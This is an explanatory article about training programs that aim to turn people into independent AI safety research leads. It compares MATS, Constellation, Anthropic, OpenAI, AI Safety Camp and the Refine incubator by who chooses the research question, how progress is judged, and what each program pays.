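# Programs designed to produce independent AI safety research leads

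## What a research lead is and why programs try to produce them

AI safety is research that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm through misuse, accidents, or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Technical work happens mainly in the safety teams of AI companies, nonprofit research groups, and university labs. Since the early 2020s, a number of training programs have supplied these groups with staff. Most are mentor-led fellowships, in which a newcomer spends a few months on a project within an established researcher's agenda. The best known is MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which runs for 10 to 12 weeks. According to MATS's *Winter 2026*, fellows who show promise can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

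A smaller set of programs tries to produce research leads. A research lead chooses the research questions for a line of work and directs other people on it, either inside an existing organization or at the head of a new one. The questions usually form a research agenda, which is a connected set of questions and methods large enough to occupy several people for years, with reasons for thinking the answers would reduce risk. Programs for producing leads include long residencies, some fellowships run by AI companies, incubators that help founders start organizations, and open calls in which a funder invites people to propose something new.

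### Contributors, independent researchers and leads

People in the field have long distinguished research leads from research contributors. Drawing on a career FAQ by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022) writes in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* that contributors add value mainly by executing projects quickly, and leads mainly by choosing good projects and leading them. The roles overlap in practice, since leads need some skill at execution and contributors have to decide how to move a project forward. The default training for a lead is a PhD. As of April 2022, the guide could point to only ten people without one who were doing a lead's work and were clearly worth funding. But a PhD takes years, and people who expect very powerful AI soon doubt they have that long, which is part of the appeal of a shorter program.

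In late 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, invited professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers to apply for residencies of six weeks to six months, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. All residents carry out projects on problems that Anthropic researchers have outlined, under a mentor from the company, so even a physicist who has run a laboratory for twenty years would work as a contributor.

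An independent researcher works on their own questions, usually on a grant and without an employer, and may or may not lead others. The Anchor track of the MATS Residency is similar but pays a salary. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* recommends the track to people whose main hurdle is "scaling my ideas without becoming a manager". These residents pursue their own research plans for one or two years, supported by computing and operations staff, and need not supervise anyone.

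Geoffrey Irving is a research lead who heads Resolution, a new alignment research organization. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) approved a $160 million grant to Resolution. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) calls this its largest AI safety grant. The grant can pay for many researchers, who need a research lead to decide what they work on.

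### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, organization heads, funders and others about the kinds of people the field needed. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) reports the results and sorts researchers into three types, whose names are still used.

| Type | Main strength | Examples given | Demand in early 2024 |
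|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Original conceptual thinking that links theory to experiment and helps to choose between agendas | Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger, Alex Turner | Low almost everywhere; somewhat higher in academia |
| Iterator | Running many experiments in quick succession and learning from each | Ethan Perez, Neel Nanda, Chris Olah, Dan Hendrycks | High almost everywhere, and the first choice of AI companies and of groups with fewer than 10 staff |
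| Amplifier | Managing people and projects, and communicating, with enough technical grounding to be useful | Most staff of training programs, MATS included | The first choice of groups with 10 to 30 staff |

The types differ in how hard they are to find and train. Iterators have a visible record of papers and code, and even inexperienced ones can help a team with a backlog of experiments. Amplifiers mostly learn their skills in ordinary jobs outside the field. Connectors take the longest to develop. They learn by arguing with other researchers, with little to show along the way, and inexperienced ones tend to contribute little. One interviewee, asked whether the organization could use another person with big ideas, said there were plenty of such people and their ideas were often not very good. Connectors are also hard to spot early. The reliable method that interviewees most widely agreed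 on was for several experts to talk with the person at length, usually over some weeks.

Programs that ask for new agendas, such as the Refine incubator of 2022, aim at Connectors, but leads can also be Iterators. Rogers-Smith's two examples of people who set good, novel agendas are Christiano, whom MATS calls a Connector, and Olah, whom MATS calls an Iterator. Perez, the model Iterator, leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. yams and colleagues expected experienced Iterators to do well in many jobs suited to Connectors. A lead needs the judgment to choose questions, which either type can develop, and enough of the Amplifier's skill to keep other people working on them. That combination may be rare. Several interviewees at growing groups said that research vision seemed to go with an unwillingness to compromise.

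The low demand for Connectors in 2024 is weak evidence against lead programs, because hiring demand is a poor guide to how many new teams the field could use. A small research group typically forms around one Connector's ideas and has no use for a second. One commenter on the MATS report compared the question to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. A co-author replied that the team had deliberately said little about the talent needed to found new organizations. Answering a different comment, a co-author reported that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. Those proportions suggest that even a healthy field would need few leads relative to other contributors, and that a program for leads should expect small numbers.

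### A working test

Strengths of character do not settle whether someone is a lead, and job titles are no better. As Rogers-Smith's guide noted, Google DeepMind distinguished Research Scientists from Research Engineers but let both lead projects, while OpenAI and Anthropic called everyone a Member of Technical Staff. A usable test has to look at what the person does. Someone counts as a research lead who

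1. chose the agenda,
2. directs at least one other researcher on it,
3. controls a budget or decides on hiring, and
4. has kept this up for a stated period, by default twelve months.

The third condition excludes a senior fellow who supervises an intern using a mentor's funding, because that arrangement ends when the mentor loses interest. The fourth is there because anyone with a first grant can look like a lead for several months. Twelve months is a convention that matches both the longest MATS extension and the point at which MATS reviews the independence of its Anchor residents. The test doesn't measure the quality of the agenda, so a person can pass it while leading five people on useless research.

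Under Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for founders, an individual with no legal entity can receive a first grant of $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, according to the call's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A solo grantee has an agenda and a budget, but is an independent researcher until they take on another researcher. The period required by the fourth condition does not start before then. Many people whom programs describe as having "founded an agenda" are in this position.

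Team leads inside companies present the opposite problem, because they clearly direct other researchers but outsiders can less easily tell whether they chose the agenda. Anthropic, for example, names Perez, Hubinger and Sara Price as heads of three alignment teams. Interviewees at AI companies told MATS in 2024 that their safety teams had a long backlog of experiments that nobody had yet run, and a person who works through a backlog that others drew up is managing research without leading it. DeepMind has separate roles for the two, People Manager and Research Lead. A team lead counts as a research lead when papers, talks or the team's history show that they chose the questions, and remains a doubtful case when the only evidence is the title.

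### Why funders and program staff think leads are scarce

MATS repeated its interviews in late 2025, this time with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, whose main complaint was a shortage of senior people who could supervise. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. Groups that have the money to grow therefore turn away promising juniors and wait for people who can set an agenda and work without oversight from the first day. Organizations still preferred Iterators, but a majority of the technical ones expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experimental work. Anthropic gave a similar reason for opening its residency, saying that the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing matters more as models improve.

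Increased funding has made the problem more acute. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Its staff do not believe that the supply of people has kept up. In Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, from December 2025, the head of its AI governance team wrote that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want done, which is why staff had begun designing projects themselves and headhunting people to run them. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), by MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, blames incentives that give researchers more pay, status and access to the right offices than people who build organizations. Kidd adds that the cautious, skeptical temperament that draws people to AI risk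 does not lead them to start companies.

These are all interested parties. Kidd labeled the essay "hot takes" and declared a conflict of interest, and Coefficient Giving was recruiting when it described the shortage. Another of its recruiting posts, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, instead describes a shortage of advisers who can vet projects and find founders for them. In the 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues checked the common claim that research leadership was the field's main bottleneck and found it only partly true. It held mostly for mid-sized groups that wanted more leadership capacity, and even there skill with people often mattered more than deep insight. The shortage looks real, but part of it is a shortage of competent managers, which a program that selects for original ideas will not fix.

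### From the first pilot to the residencies

MATS began in 2021–22 as a pilot for five people. Kidd, one of the five, told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that they did a six-week, part-time reading group and then research projects of about two months. MATS first took open applications in summer 2022, the same year that Refine tried to produce new agendas directly. In the winter of 2024–25 Catalyze Impact ran a pilot incubator in London with eleven young organizations. Kidd could list several more incubators by November 2025, including Seldon Lab and one at Constellation, a shared research office in Berkeley. In July 2026 the research institute GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) advertised a salaried year for would-be founders with $150,000 in seed funding. MATS opened applications for its 6-to-24-month residency on August 25, and Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind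 in September. MATS's *Autumn 2026* cohort included the program's first track for founders and field-builders. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) listed deadlines on November 11 for an incubator week run by the course provider BlueDot and on November 22 for the Anthropic Residency.

### Picking leads and making them

A program can have an impressive list of alumni because it changed the people it admitted, or because it admitted people who would have succeeded anyway, which is a selection effect. A funder needs to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the program. Suppose a program admits 50 people and ten of them are research leads five years later. If seven of the ten would have become leads anyway, the program produced three. It may also have helped some of the other seven become leads a year or two sooner, which has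 some value to a funder who thinks time is short.

These programs likely select strongly for existing research ability. MATS has described its general aim as finding people who already have that ability and turning them toward alignment, and yams and colleagues wrote that a ten-week program depends heavily on identifying talent, so it is safer to choose applicants who are 90 percent of the way there. Kidd reported in the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS's admission rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. Selection can also favor the wrong quality. Kidd granted in the same exchange that the fraction of strong Connectors in each cohort seemed to have fallen, though their absolute number had generally grown with the program.

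A program can be useful for identifying good researchers even if it teaches them nothing. Employers told MATS in 2025 that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who execute well under close supervision, and a longer residency could make that difference clearer. Kidd made a related point to Haimes, saying that MATS alumni who founded organizations were bound to be good researchers anyway, but that the program also gave them references from well-known mentors, which bring in the first few months of funding. If that is right, the program's contribution is a kind of certification, which could be decisive for someone whom no funder has heard of.

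Founders sometimes say that their organization would not exist without a particular program. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, says in a recruiting post by MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Hobbhahn knows Apollo's history better than anyone else, but he cannot observe what would have happened without MATS, and MATS chose the quotation. Programs also claim credit for indirect connections. MATS lists Resolution, the organization Irving leads, among those that its researchers founded, but the connection in MATS's description of its residency tracks is through Timaeus, a smaller group that MATS fellows co-founded and that has since become part of Resolution.

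Sources of evidence differ in how well they can distinguish training people to become leads from selecting people who would have become leads anyway. Program documents show what organizers intend and fund, and post-mortems show what they think went wrong. Grant lists and organizational records show that someone obtained money or hired staff, which bears directly on whether that person is a lead. Alumni surveys usually report a placement rate, the share of alumni who have a job in the field at a given time, but most of those jobs are not lead roles. Tracing current leads back to the programs they attended counts leads more accurately but omits attendees who did not become leads. None of these sources includes data on what happened to rejected applicants. Some studies of academic awards do, and compare people who narrowly won an award with people who narrowly missed it, on the assumption that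 the two groups are otherwise alike. Trials of management training go further by assigning the training at random, though to managers in other fields.

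## Program documents: mentor-led fellowships, company fellowships and residencies

Almost every program for AI safety researchers offers "independent" work, but organizers use the word for different arrangements. OpenAI uses it for research by people outside the company. In the MATS fellowship, it describes someone with their own project within a mentor's agenda. Constellation, the shared research office in Berkeley, uses it for fellows who have no mentor. Residents in MATS's new long program will choose what to study. A research lead has to choose the question, so the main thing to check in each program is when, if ever, a senior researcher hands that choice to the participant.

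Calls for applications and program pages are good evidence on this point. Their rules on pay, deadlines and review also create incentives that an outsider can predict. For instance, fellows who need to finish a paper in four months have a reason to avoid questions that might take two years.

The same documents are poor evidence of whether the programs work. Organizers write them to attract applicants, and the documents don't show how often mentors overrule fellows or whether fellows' judgment improves. Program designs also change faster than results come in. Anthropic announced its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. By late 2026 the program lasted four months and, according to Anthropic, more than 200 fellows had taken part. The pilot group's later work is therefore weak evidence about the current version.

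### The MATS fellowship and its extension

People apply to MATS in two stages. They first choose one or more broad tracks, such as Empirical, Theory, or Policy & Governance. Those who pass choose streams within a track, each run by one or more mentors with their own agenda, and may have to interview, take coding tests or submit writing samples. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors, which is a fair comparison because the choice of stream determines most of what a fellow will study.

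How much say fellows have over their projects depends on the mentor. For autumn 2026, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks planned to assign the project direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group, mentor and fellow discuss possible projects and pick one that suits the center's research goals and the fellow's preferences. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects at a session where fellows can also propose ideas. Fellows then have about a week to try projects before stating their preferences. From the second week, they work under whoever pitched the project, who also makes the main decisions at its milestones. One biosecurity mentor was open to fellows proposing ideas the mentor had never considered, as long as both agreed that the project was useful and feasible.

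Two people can therefore finish the same fellowship with very different experience of choosing a research question. Most of the listed projects, though, start from something a mentor wants done. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg describes fellowship projects as bets and says applicants can use them to make an educated guess about what senior researchers believe will reduce risk.

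Fellows have plenty of freedom day to day. They work 40 hours a week and can expect at least one hour with their mentor, plus messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning and obstacles but does not set the direction. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offered fellows $6,400 a month along with housing, meals and travel, and up to $16,000 a month for computing in technical streams. Over twelve weeks, fellows get a lot of practice in deciding which experiment to run next, but much less in deciding whether the line of work is worth pursuing.

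The extension could change that, because it gives fellows another 6 to 12 months. It begins about two weeks after the main program, pays $7,680 a month, and lets fellows work from Berkeley, London or elsewhere. MATS says fellows continue to develop independent research with ongoing mentorship, and it intends their independence to grow as the program goes on. But it does not require them to write an agenda or supervise anyone, so a fellow can spend the extension finishing the mentor's project and starting the obvious follow-up.

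MATS has recently accepted roughly 80 percent of the fellows who applied for an extension. Some weaker fellows presumably don't apply, but the extension is still much less selective than the fellowship itself, which admitted 4.3 percent of applicants in summer 2025. Employers and funders therefore learn little from an extension beyond what admission to MATS already suggested, and can learn more from the work the fellow did in the extra months.

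### Constellation's Astra and Visiting Fellowships

Astra brings fellows to Constellation's office in Berkeley for five months. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists a stipend of $8,400 a month, about $15,000 a month in computing for each empirical fellow, weekly meetings with a mentor, and help from research managers. Fellows on the empirical stream work on technical topics such as evaluating or overseeing models. Constellation also helps fellows find jobs and advises those who want to start an organization on hiring, fundraising and operations.

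The strategy and governance stream that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 is more ambitious. It is for people who could take responsibility for a problem from start to finish. Constellation wrote in its announcement that organizations in its building want people who think well about strategy and act on their own initiative, and that even graduates of established safety programs often fall short of what full-time jobs require. Participants practice explaining how their work would have an impact, get feedback from senior strategists, and test their plans against the real incentives of policymakers and AI companies.

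Constellation planned to choose fellows from three groups. Junior researchers with some evidence of strategic thinking and mid-career professionals from fields such as law or national security would work with mentors. People with several years of full-time experience in AI safety could be considered for an "independent" route, in which they would choose a neglected problem that nobody had properly scoped and work on it with support from Constellation's staff but no mentor. Examples include concentration of power and ways of verifying what AI developers are doing. This route is the clearest case of an agenda program inside an ordinary fellowship.

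Constellation expects only some fellows to found organizations or develop new agendas, but considers the same skills useful to those who take jobs. The choice of mentors may matter as much as the exercises. Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors that Constellation lists, 13 work at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Fellows who do well with these mentors will be known to people who make grants, which could help them start something even if they learn nothing during the five months.

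Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* includes almost no training. Visitors spend three to six months at the Berkeley office continuing their existing work. Constellation provides housing, travel, meals and a desk, but no stipend and no compulsory activities. Applicants must already work full-time on AI safety or something close to it. In a 2025 call, Constellation described the fellowship as a place to work rather than "a mentorship program or a job", and said that the ideal visitor would have funding and either a mentor or enough experience to direct their own work. The program expects visitors to be independent already, so any benefit has to come from the conversations and collaborators they find in Berkeley.

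Even a short program for early-career people can let them choose their own question. The research track of GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027* welcomes early-career applicants and lets participants spend three months on a project of their choice. That is enough time to write a policy paper, but probably not enough to find out whether the question could keep a team busy for years.

### Company fellowships

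The Anthropic Fellows Program resembles the MATS stream that Anthropic's researchers run. Mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentors over four months. Anthropic wants the projects to fit its research priorities and end in something public, usually a paper. It gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing. In the January 2026 version of the posting, Anthropic offered a stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, roughly double what Astra pays. The fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces, not Anthropic's internal systems.

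Anthropic says it cares far more about how well applicants carry out research than about their credentials. In the January posting, it sought people who could implement ideas quickly and were interested in a full-time role at the company. It promised no job offers but mentioned a possible extension and said that strong performance might indicate a good fit. A sizable minority of fellows have gone on to jobs at Anthropic. The sensible strategy for an ambitious fellow is to choose a promising idea from a respected mentor and execute it very well. This is good preparation for work as an Iterator and may eventually produce people who lead, but it gives fellows little practice in setting an agenda during the four months.

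A good paper also doesn't show who had the idea. Anthropic's posting lists *Subliminal Learning*, a study showing that a model can pass on behavioral traits through data that seems unrelated to them, among its fellows' projects. The posting names the fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le, along with mentors including Samuel Marks and Owain Evans. An employer who wanted to know whether Cloud or Le could set a research agenda would have to ask the mentors how the project began.

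The Anthropic Residency for established technical leaders keeps the same division of labor. Anthropic does not expect residents to arrive as experts in machine learning, so it adds time for self-study and talks on the subject. It aims for each resident to be able to continue in AI research full-time afterwards. Many residents have already set agendas in physics or software. Anthropic is betting that their judgment about what to work on will carry over once they understand the new field, so they would become independent after the residency, in their next job.

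In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship for people outside the company, to run from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows have OpenAI mentors, can work remotely or at Constellation, and must produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI provides a stipend, computing support and credits for using its models, but no access to internal systems. The announcement lists priority areas, including robustness, privacy and the oversight of AI agents, but does not explain how mentors and fellows decide on a project. It also does not state how much funding fellows receive. Particle.news, a news aggregator, reported in *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* that they receive $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in computing credits, the same amounts Anthropic offers.

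OpenAI's fellows are independent in that they are outsiders. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that the company posted the call hours after a New Yorker investigation into its dissolved safety teams, and that the fellowship directs outside researchers to safety questions at a distance from the company without rebuilding those teams. That distance can protect a researcher's freedom to criticize OpenAI, but a fellow who cannot see internal systems can only set an agenda around what is visible from outside. OpenAI also announced no extension or follow-on grant for fellows.

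### AI Safety Camp's project leads

AI Safety Camp is an online, part-time program in which applicants propose projects and lead teams on them. It pays participants little or nothing, but they do more of a research lead's daily work than fellows in the expensive programs do.

In the edition that ran from January to April 2026, would-be leads submitted a proposal by late September 2025. An organizer then worked with each of them to improve it, and judged the revised version three weeks later. According to AI Safety Camp, organizers assessed four things:

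- how the project would make the world safer if it succeeded
- whether the plan was sound and a remote team could carry it out in three months
- what harm it might do, above all by speeding up AI capabilities
- whether the lead had the skill, time and commitment to avoid letting a team down

The program then posted accepted plans on a public website, where anyone could apply to join. Leads reviewed the applications for their own projects and chose their teams by December 21. Leads had to work on their project for at least ten hours a week. For research projects, a year of a PhD or an earlier safety program was enough experience, and the idea did not need to be original as long as the lead understood it.

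The format began as a fix for an administrative problem. In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, one of the organizers explains that the first five camps admitted participants before anyone had a project, then let them brainstorm and form teams. Some teams agreed only superficially on what they wanted to do. Since the eighth camp, in 2023, leads have had to arrive with a plan, so each team has a clear direction from the start and the organizers don't have to select hundreds of people. Leads chose 192 of 420 applicants for the tenth camp. The organizer regards mentoring by leads as a bonus, notes that the lead is not always the most senior person on the team, and expects participants to get more from the lessons and contacts than the world gets from three months of part-time output.

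That is a modest claim, and the program's resources are also modest. For its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp sought money to pay $1,500 per lead and $1,000 per team member, but it had no funds for stipends when applications opened. Its budget for the twelfth edition allowed up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. Organizers vet each plan before the start, and for the twelfth edition they planned to examine the research assumptions behind proposals more rigorously. This would help with a weakness of the design. After the start, no expert is regularly responsible for telling a lead that the question was a poor one, so a lead can learn to recruit and coordinate people without learning to choose better problems.

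### The MATS Residency

The MATS Residency is an attempt to support people long enough to develop an agenda. According to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, the program will take up to 30 residents a year for 6 to 24 months each. They will receive $155,000 to $285,000 a year plus benefits, up to $25,000 for relocation, and computing with no preset limit. At those rates, salaries for 30 people would cost $4.7 million to $8.6 million a year. Residents must spend at least a third of the program in person at a MATS office in London, Berkeley or Washington, DC.

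**Bridge** is a 6-to-24-month track for experienced people moving into AI safety or changing direction within it. MATS gives newcomers an orientation week and a short "translation sprint" in their first block of work, and a placement desk looks for openings and writes referral letters. The track suits a professor on sabbatical or a security engineer who has no record in the field. MATS also intended it for alumni who currently cannot join a leading AI company. Residents write their own research plans but are expected to move into jobs, many of which will be contributor roles.

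**Anchor** is a one- to two-year staff position for people who have a research program but no obvious place to pursue it. Applicants must explain why the position suits them better than a PhD or postdoc, and describe their best evidence that they can make progress on an open-ended problem. MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates* asks for two referees who have directly supervised or evaluated the applicant's work. From the second block, residents check in with a peer every two weeks.

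**Incubation** lasts 6 to 24 months and is for individuals or teams who want to start a new agenda, and perhaps an organization to pursue it. MATS excludes people who want to join or extend an existing agenda and requires at least one member of a team to have shown research ability. Applicants must explain what is new about their direction and why it needs dedicated time, and submit a plan for the first 90 days, including what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop the project. A governance and publication plan covers who oversees the work and how the founders will handle results that others could misuse.

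Applicants to every track also say what they would do if MATS turned them down. These answers could help researchers estimate the program's effect. If MATS kept the answers and followed up with both residents and rejected applicants after two or three years, it could compare what people expected to do without the Residency with what they actually did. MATS has not announced such a study.

#### Blocks and reviews

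Within two weeks of arrival, each resident agrees on an individual schedule with MATS staff. Work is divided into blocks, usually of 12 weeks, though a Bridge resident's first block can be as short as six. At the end of each block, the resident submits a Milestone Package covering the completed work, the evidence it produced and the objectives for the next block. According to MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*, a panel of MATS staff and outside advisors reviews the package, looking for evidence it can check as well as the resident's own account. The panel's judgment informs what support the resident receives next, and advisors can recommend whether that support should continue.

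MATS calls the advisors "a resource, not a line of oversight". They do not supervise residents from day to day, and residents decide whom to consult between reviews. But an advisor who makes a recommendation about continued support has some power over a resident. The advisors come from organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the British and American government AI institutes. A resident whose agenda assumes that those organizations are doing the wrong work would have reason to wonder how the panel will respond to it.

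MATS's plan to review residents every 12 weeks also fits awkwardly with its wish for them to work on questions that "take years, not weeks". Frequent reviews can keep a person working alone from losing months on a dead end, and they let the program shift money away from failed projects. But they may also lead residents to choose objectives they can document in a quarter. The reviews would suit Iterators better and be hardest on Connectors, who are the most likely to have a new agenda and the least likely to have something to show every 12 weeks.

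MATS has taken some precautions to keep quarterly reviews from pushing residents toward low-risk projects. Residents write their own objectives, Anchor residents have no fixed publication schedule, and MATS says it expects some projects to miss their original goals. Whether these precautions work will depend largely on what the panel accepts as evidence, which ought to include a careful argument that an approach cannot work.

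#### The decisions at three and twelve months

Incubation residents have an important review early, at the end of the first twelve-week block. In this Funding Evaluation Workshop, advisors give input and may make recommendations to founders or funders. The block is about as long as the 90-day plan residents submitted with their applications, so reviewers can compare the results with the stopping conditions the founders wrote before they had invested any effort. People who have spent a year on an idea are often bad at judging whether to drop it, and a written condition gives founders and reviewers a standard to refer to. It only helps if it is specific. A condition such as "We will stop if the approach seems unpromising" is too vague to commit anyone to stopping.

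Anchor residents have longer, up to two years. At 12 months, those making strong progress enter an Independence Pathway Review, which gives them substantive feedback to guide a second year. MATS describes the review as advice, so the second year depends on the earlier judgment that progress has been strong, for which MATS has published no standard. MATS also names no destination for Anchor residents who complete two years. They get the same 4 to 8 weeks of light support as everyone else, while Bridge residents also have the placement desk and Incubation residents get help with fundraising and launch, or with an orderly shutdown. A resident whose agenda needs a decade would have to continue it at a university, at a company or on a new grant.

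There are no results yet. The first application window closed on October 31, 2026. MATS scheduled interviews and paid work tests for the first week of December, final decisions by the end of the year, and the first arrivals for early 2027. The first full-length Anchor and Incubation residencies will end in 2029, so any announcement about founders or grants before then will come from people who moved quickly or arrived with a plan.

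### The designs side by side

| Program | Who chooses the question | Who judges progress | Length | Money for the participant | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | Usually the mentor, or both together | Mentor, with a research manager | 10–12 weeks | $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel | Application for an extension, or a job |
| MATS extension | Fellow, with continued mentorship | Mentor | 6–12 months | $7,680 a month | A job, a grant or a new organization |
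| Astra | Mentor and fellow; fellow alone on the independent route | Mentor or Constellation staff | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Help with jobs or with founding |
| Visiting Fellowship | Visitor | The visitor's own employer or funder | 3–6 months | Housing, travel and meals | Return to existing work |
| Anthropic Fellows | Mentors propose, fellows choose and shape | Anthropic mentor | 4 months | $3,850 a week in early 2026 | Possible extension or job offer |
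| Anthropic Residency | Anthropic researchers outline problems | Anthropic mentor | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–$500,000 a year, pro rata | Full-time AI research, at Anthropic or elsewhere |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Within OpenAI's priority areas | OpenAI mentor | Just under 5 months | $3,850 a week, reportedly | A required research output |
| AI Safety Camp | Project lead | Organizers, before the start | 3 months, part-time | Usually none | Team disbands or continues by itself |
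| MATS Residency: Bridge | Resident | Panel, about every 12 weeks | 6–24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year | Placement desk |
| MATS Residency: Anchor | Resident | Panel, every 12 weeks | 1–2 years | $155,000–$285,000 a year | Short period of support |
| MATS Residency: Incubation | Resident or founding team | Panel, every 12 weeks | 6–24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year | Fundraising and launch, or wind-down |

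With a few exceptions, organizers let only participants who have already shown they can choose a research question do so. Visiting Fellows arrive with a project, Astra's independent route is for people with years in the field, and Anchor applicants must show that they have handled an open-ended problem before. This is a reasonable way to spend money, but it makes the selection effect strongest in the programs that give the most freedom. AI Safety Camp and GovAI's research track let less experienced people choose, so research leads who come out of them are somewhat less likely to have been leads when they arrived.

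Practice in directing other people is even rarer. Of the programs in the table, only AI Safety Camp requires it, for about three months. A fellow at MATS or Anthropic may collaborate with others but answers to a mentor. Anchor residents don't have to supervise anyone, so one could succeed fully in the program and still be an independent researcher rather than a research lead. Incubation residents can arrive as a team or build one, and they are the most likely of any participants to meet all four conditions for a research lead. To do so, they would still need to raise money or gain control over hiring, and then keep the work going for a year.

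Pay is another incentive to choose Anthropic's programs over a MATS residency, and MATS cannot remove it alone. At the January 2026 rate, an Anthropic fellow with no record in AI safety earned the equivalent of about $200,000 a year. MATS will pay less than that to residents at the lower end of its scale, even though they are supposed to bring a substantial body of work. The difference is larger for established technical leaders. The most that MATS will pay them to pursue their own questions is well below the bottom of the Anthropic Residency's scale.

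## Post-mortems of programs that asked for new agendas

Since 2022, a few groups have tried to get new research directions from people who were new to alignment or had not yet worked independently. The clearest case is Refine, a three-month incubator that Adam Shimi ran in 2022 at Conjecture, a for-profit alignment startup in London. Shimi set a demanding target in advance and later wrote publicly that none of the participants had met it.

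### Why Shimi started Refine

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi argued that no existing approach to alignment looked like a full solution, so the field needed many more people working on the problem from different angles. He drew on the history of science, where he thought many important discoveries on very confusing problems came from a series of partial and mistaken attempts that each revealed some evidence, rather than from a lone genius. He wanted more conceptual researchers, who try to work out what the alignment problem is and what would count as solving it.

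Shimi thought three things kept such people out. Newcomers learned the field from a mentor and absorbed the mentor's assumptions. Many also believed they had to read all the earlier work first, or master mathematics, philosophy or machine learning, which Shimi considered unnecessary. And people who started alone got almost no feedback, because it came mainly from established researchers they had never met.

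MATS could not solve the first problem, since its fellows work within a mentor's agenda. Refine was structured like a startup incubator, but it was meant to produce research ideas rather than organizations, as the incubator at the think tank Rethink Priorities does. Instead of a specialist supervisor, Refine's participants had Shimi, a generalist mentor who could see some value and some faults in almost any approach. This also saved time for the few experienced conceptual researchers.

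### Three months at Conjecture

The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid for one cohort from August to October 2022. Shimi looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", then for access to unusual ideas, and last for an understanding of alignment. He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two of them knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

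The first two weeks covered the history and philosophy of science and how to tell whether an alignment idea was any good. For the next ten weeks, participants repeatedly proposed an idea and discussed with Shimi its assumptions, its limits, and what they could learn from its mistakes. They then pursued the questions the discussion had raised or, if the idea had no clear way forward, wrote it up and began another. Five established researchers, including Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, had agreed to read at least some of the results and say whether they found them exciting.

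Shimi published the results in November 2022 in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea. The fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the fifth wanted more training before working on alignment directly. Refine was supposed to produce researchers with "their own radically different agendas", so Shimi scored it 0 out of 5 and said he had no plans for another cohort.

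By other measures Refine had gone well. Participants wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, a website for research in the field. In the exit survey, all five said that they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. If Shimi had published only the survey, Refine would have looked like a complete success. Several alignment researchers also told him that the participants understood the problem deeply. Others were negative, but Shimi gave the praise more weight because people in the field are generally so critical. This reasoning favored his own program.

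### Shimi's explanation

Shimi blamed recruitment first. He had advertised on websites and chat servers popular with effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that much of the field already came from. The applicants were alike in many ways, and he never had any chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist.

He also thought he should have selected much harder for four traits that people need if they are to work as independent conceptual researchers straight after a program:

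1. They want to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible.
2. They can tolerate the emotional and material difficulties of independent research.
3. They generate their own ideas.
4. They can make mistakes and update on them.

Most participants did well on the four traits overall, but each had at least one that needed work. Refine's original criteria favored people with unusual ideas, which covers the third trait but is little help in assessing the others. Someone with unusual ideas may hate living from grant to grant, or may defend a bad idea for a year. Both problems are hard to test for in an interview, and applicants who have never worked alone may not know whether they would have them. None of the four traits concerns directing other people, so someone with all of them is ready to be an independent researcher but not necessarily a research lead.

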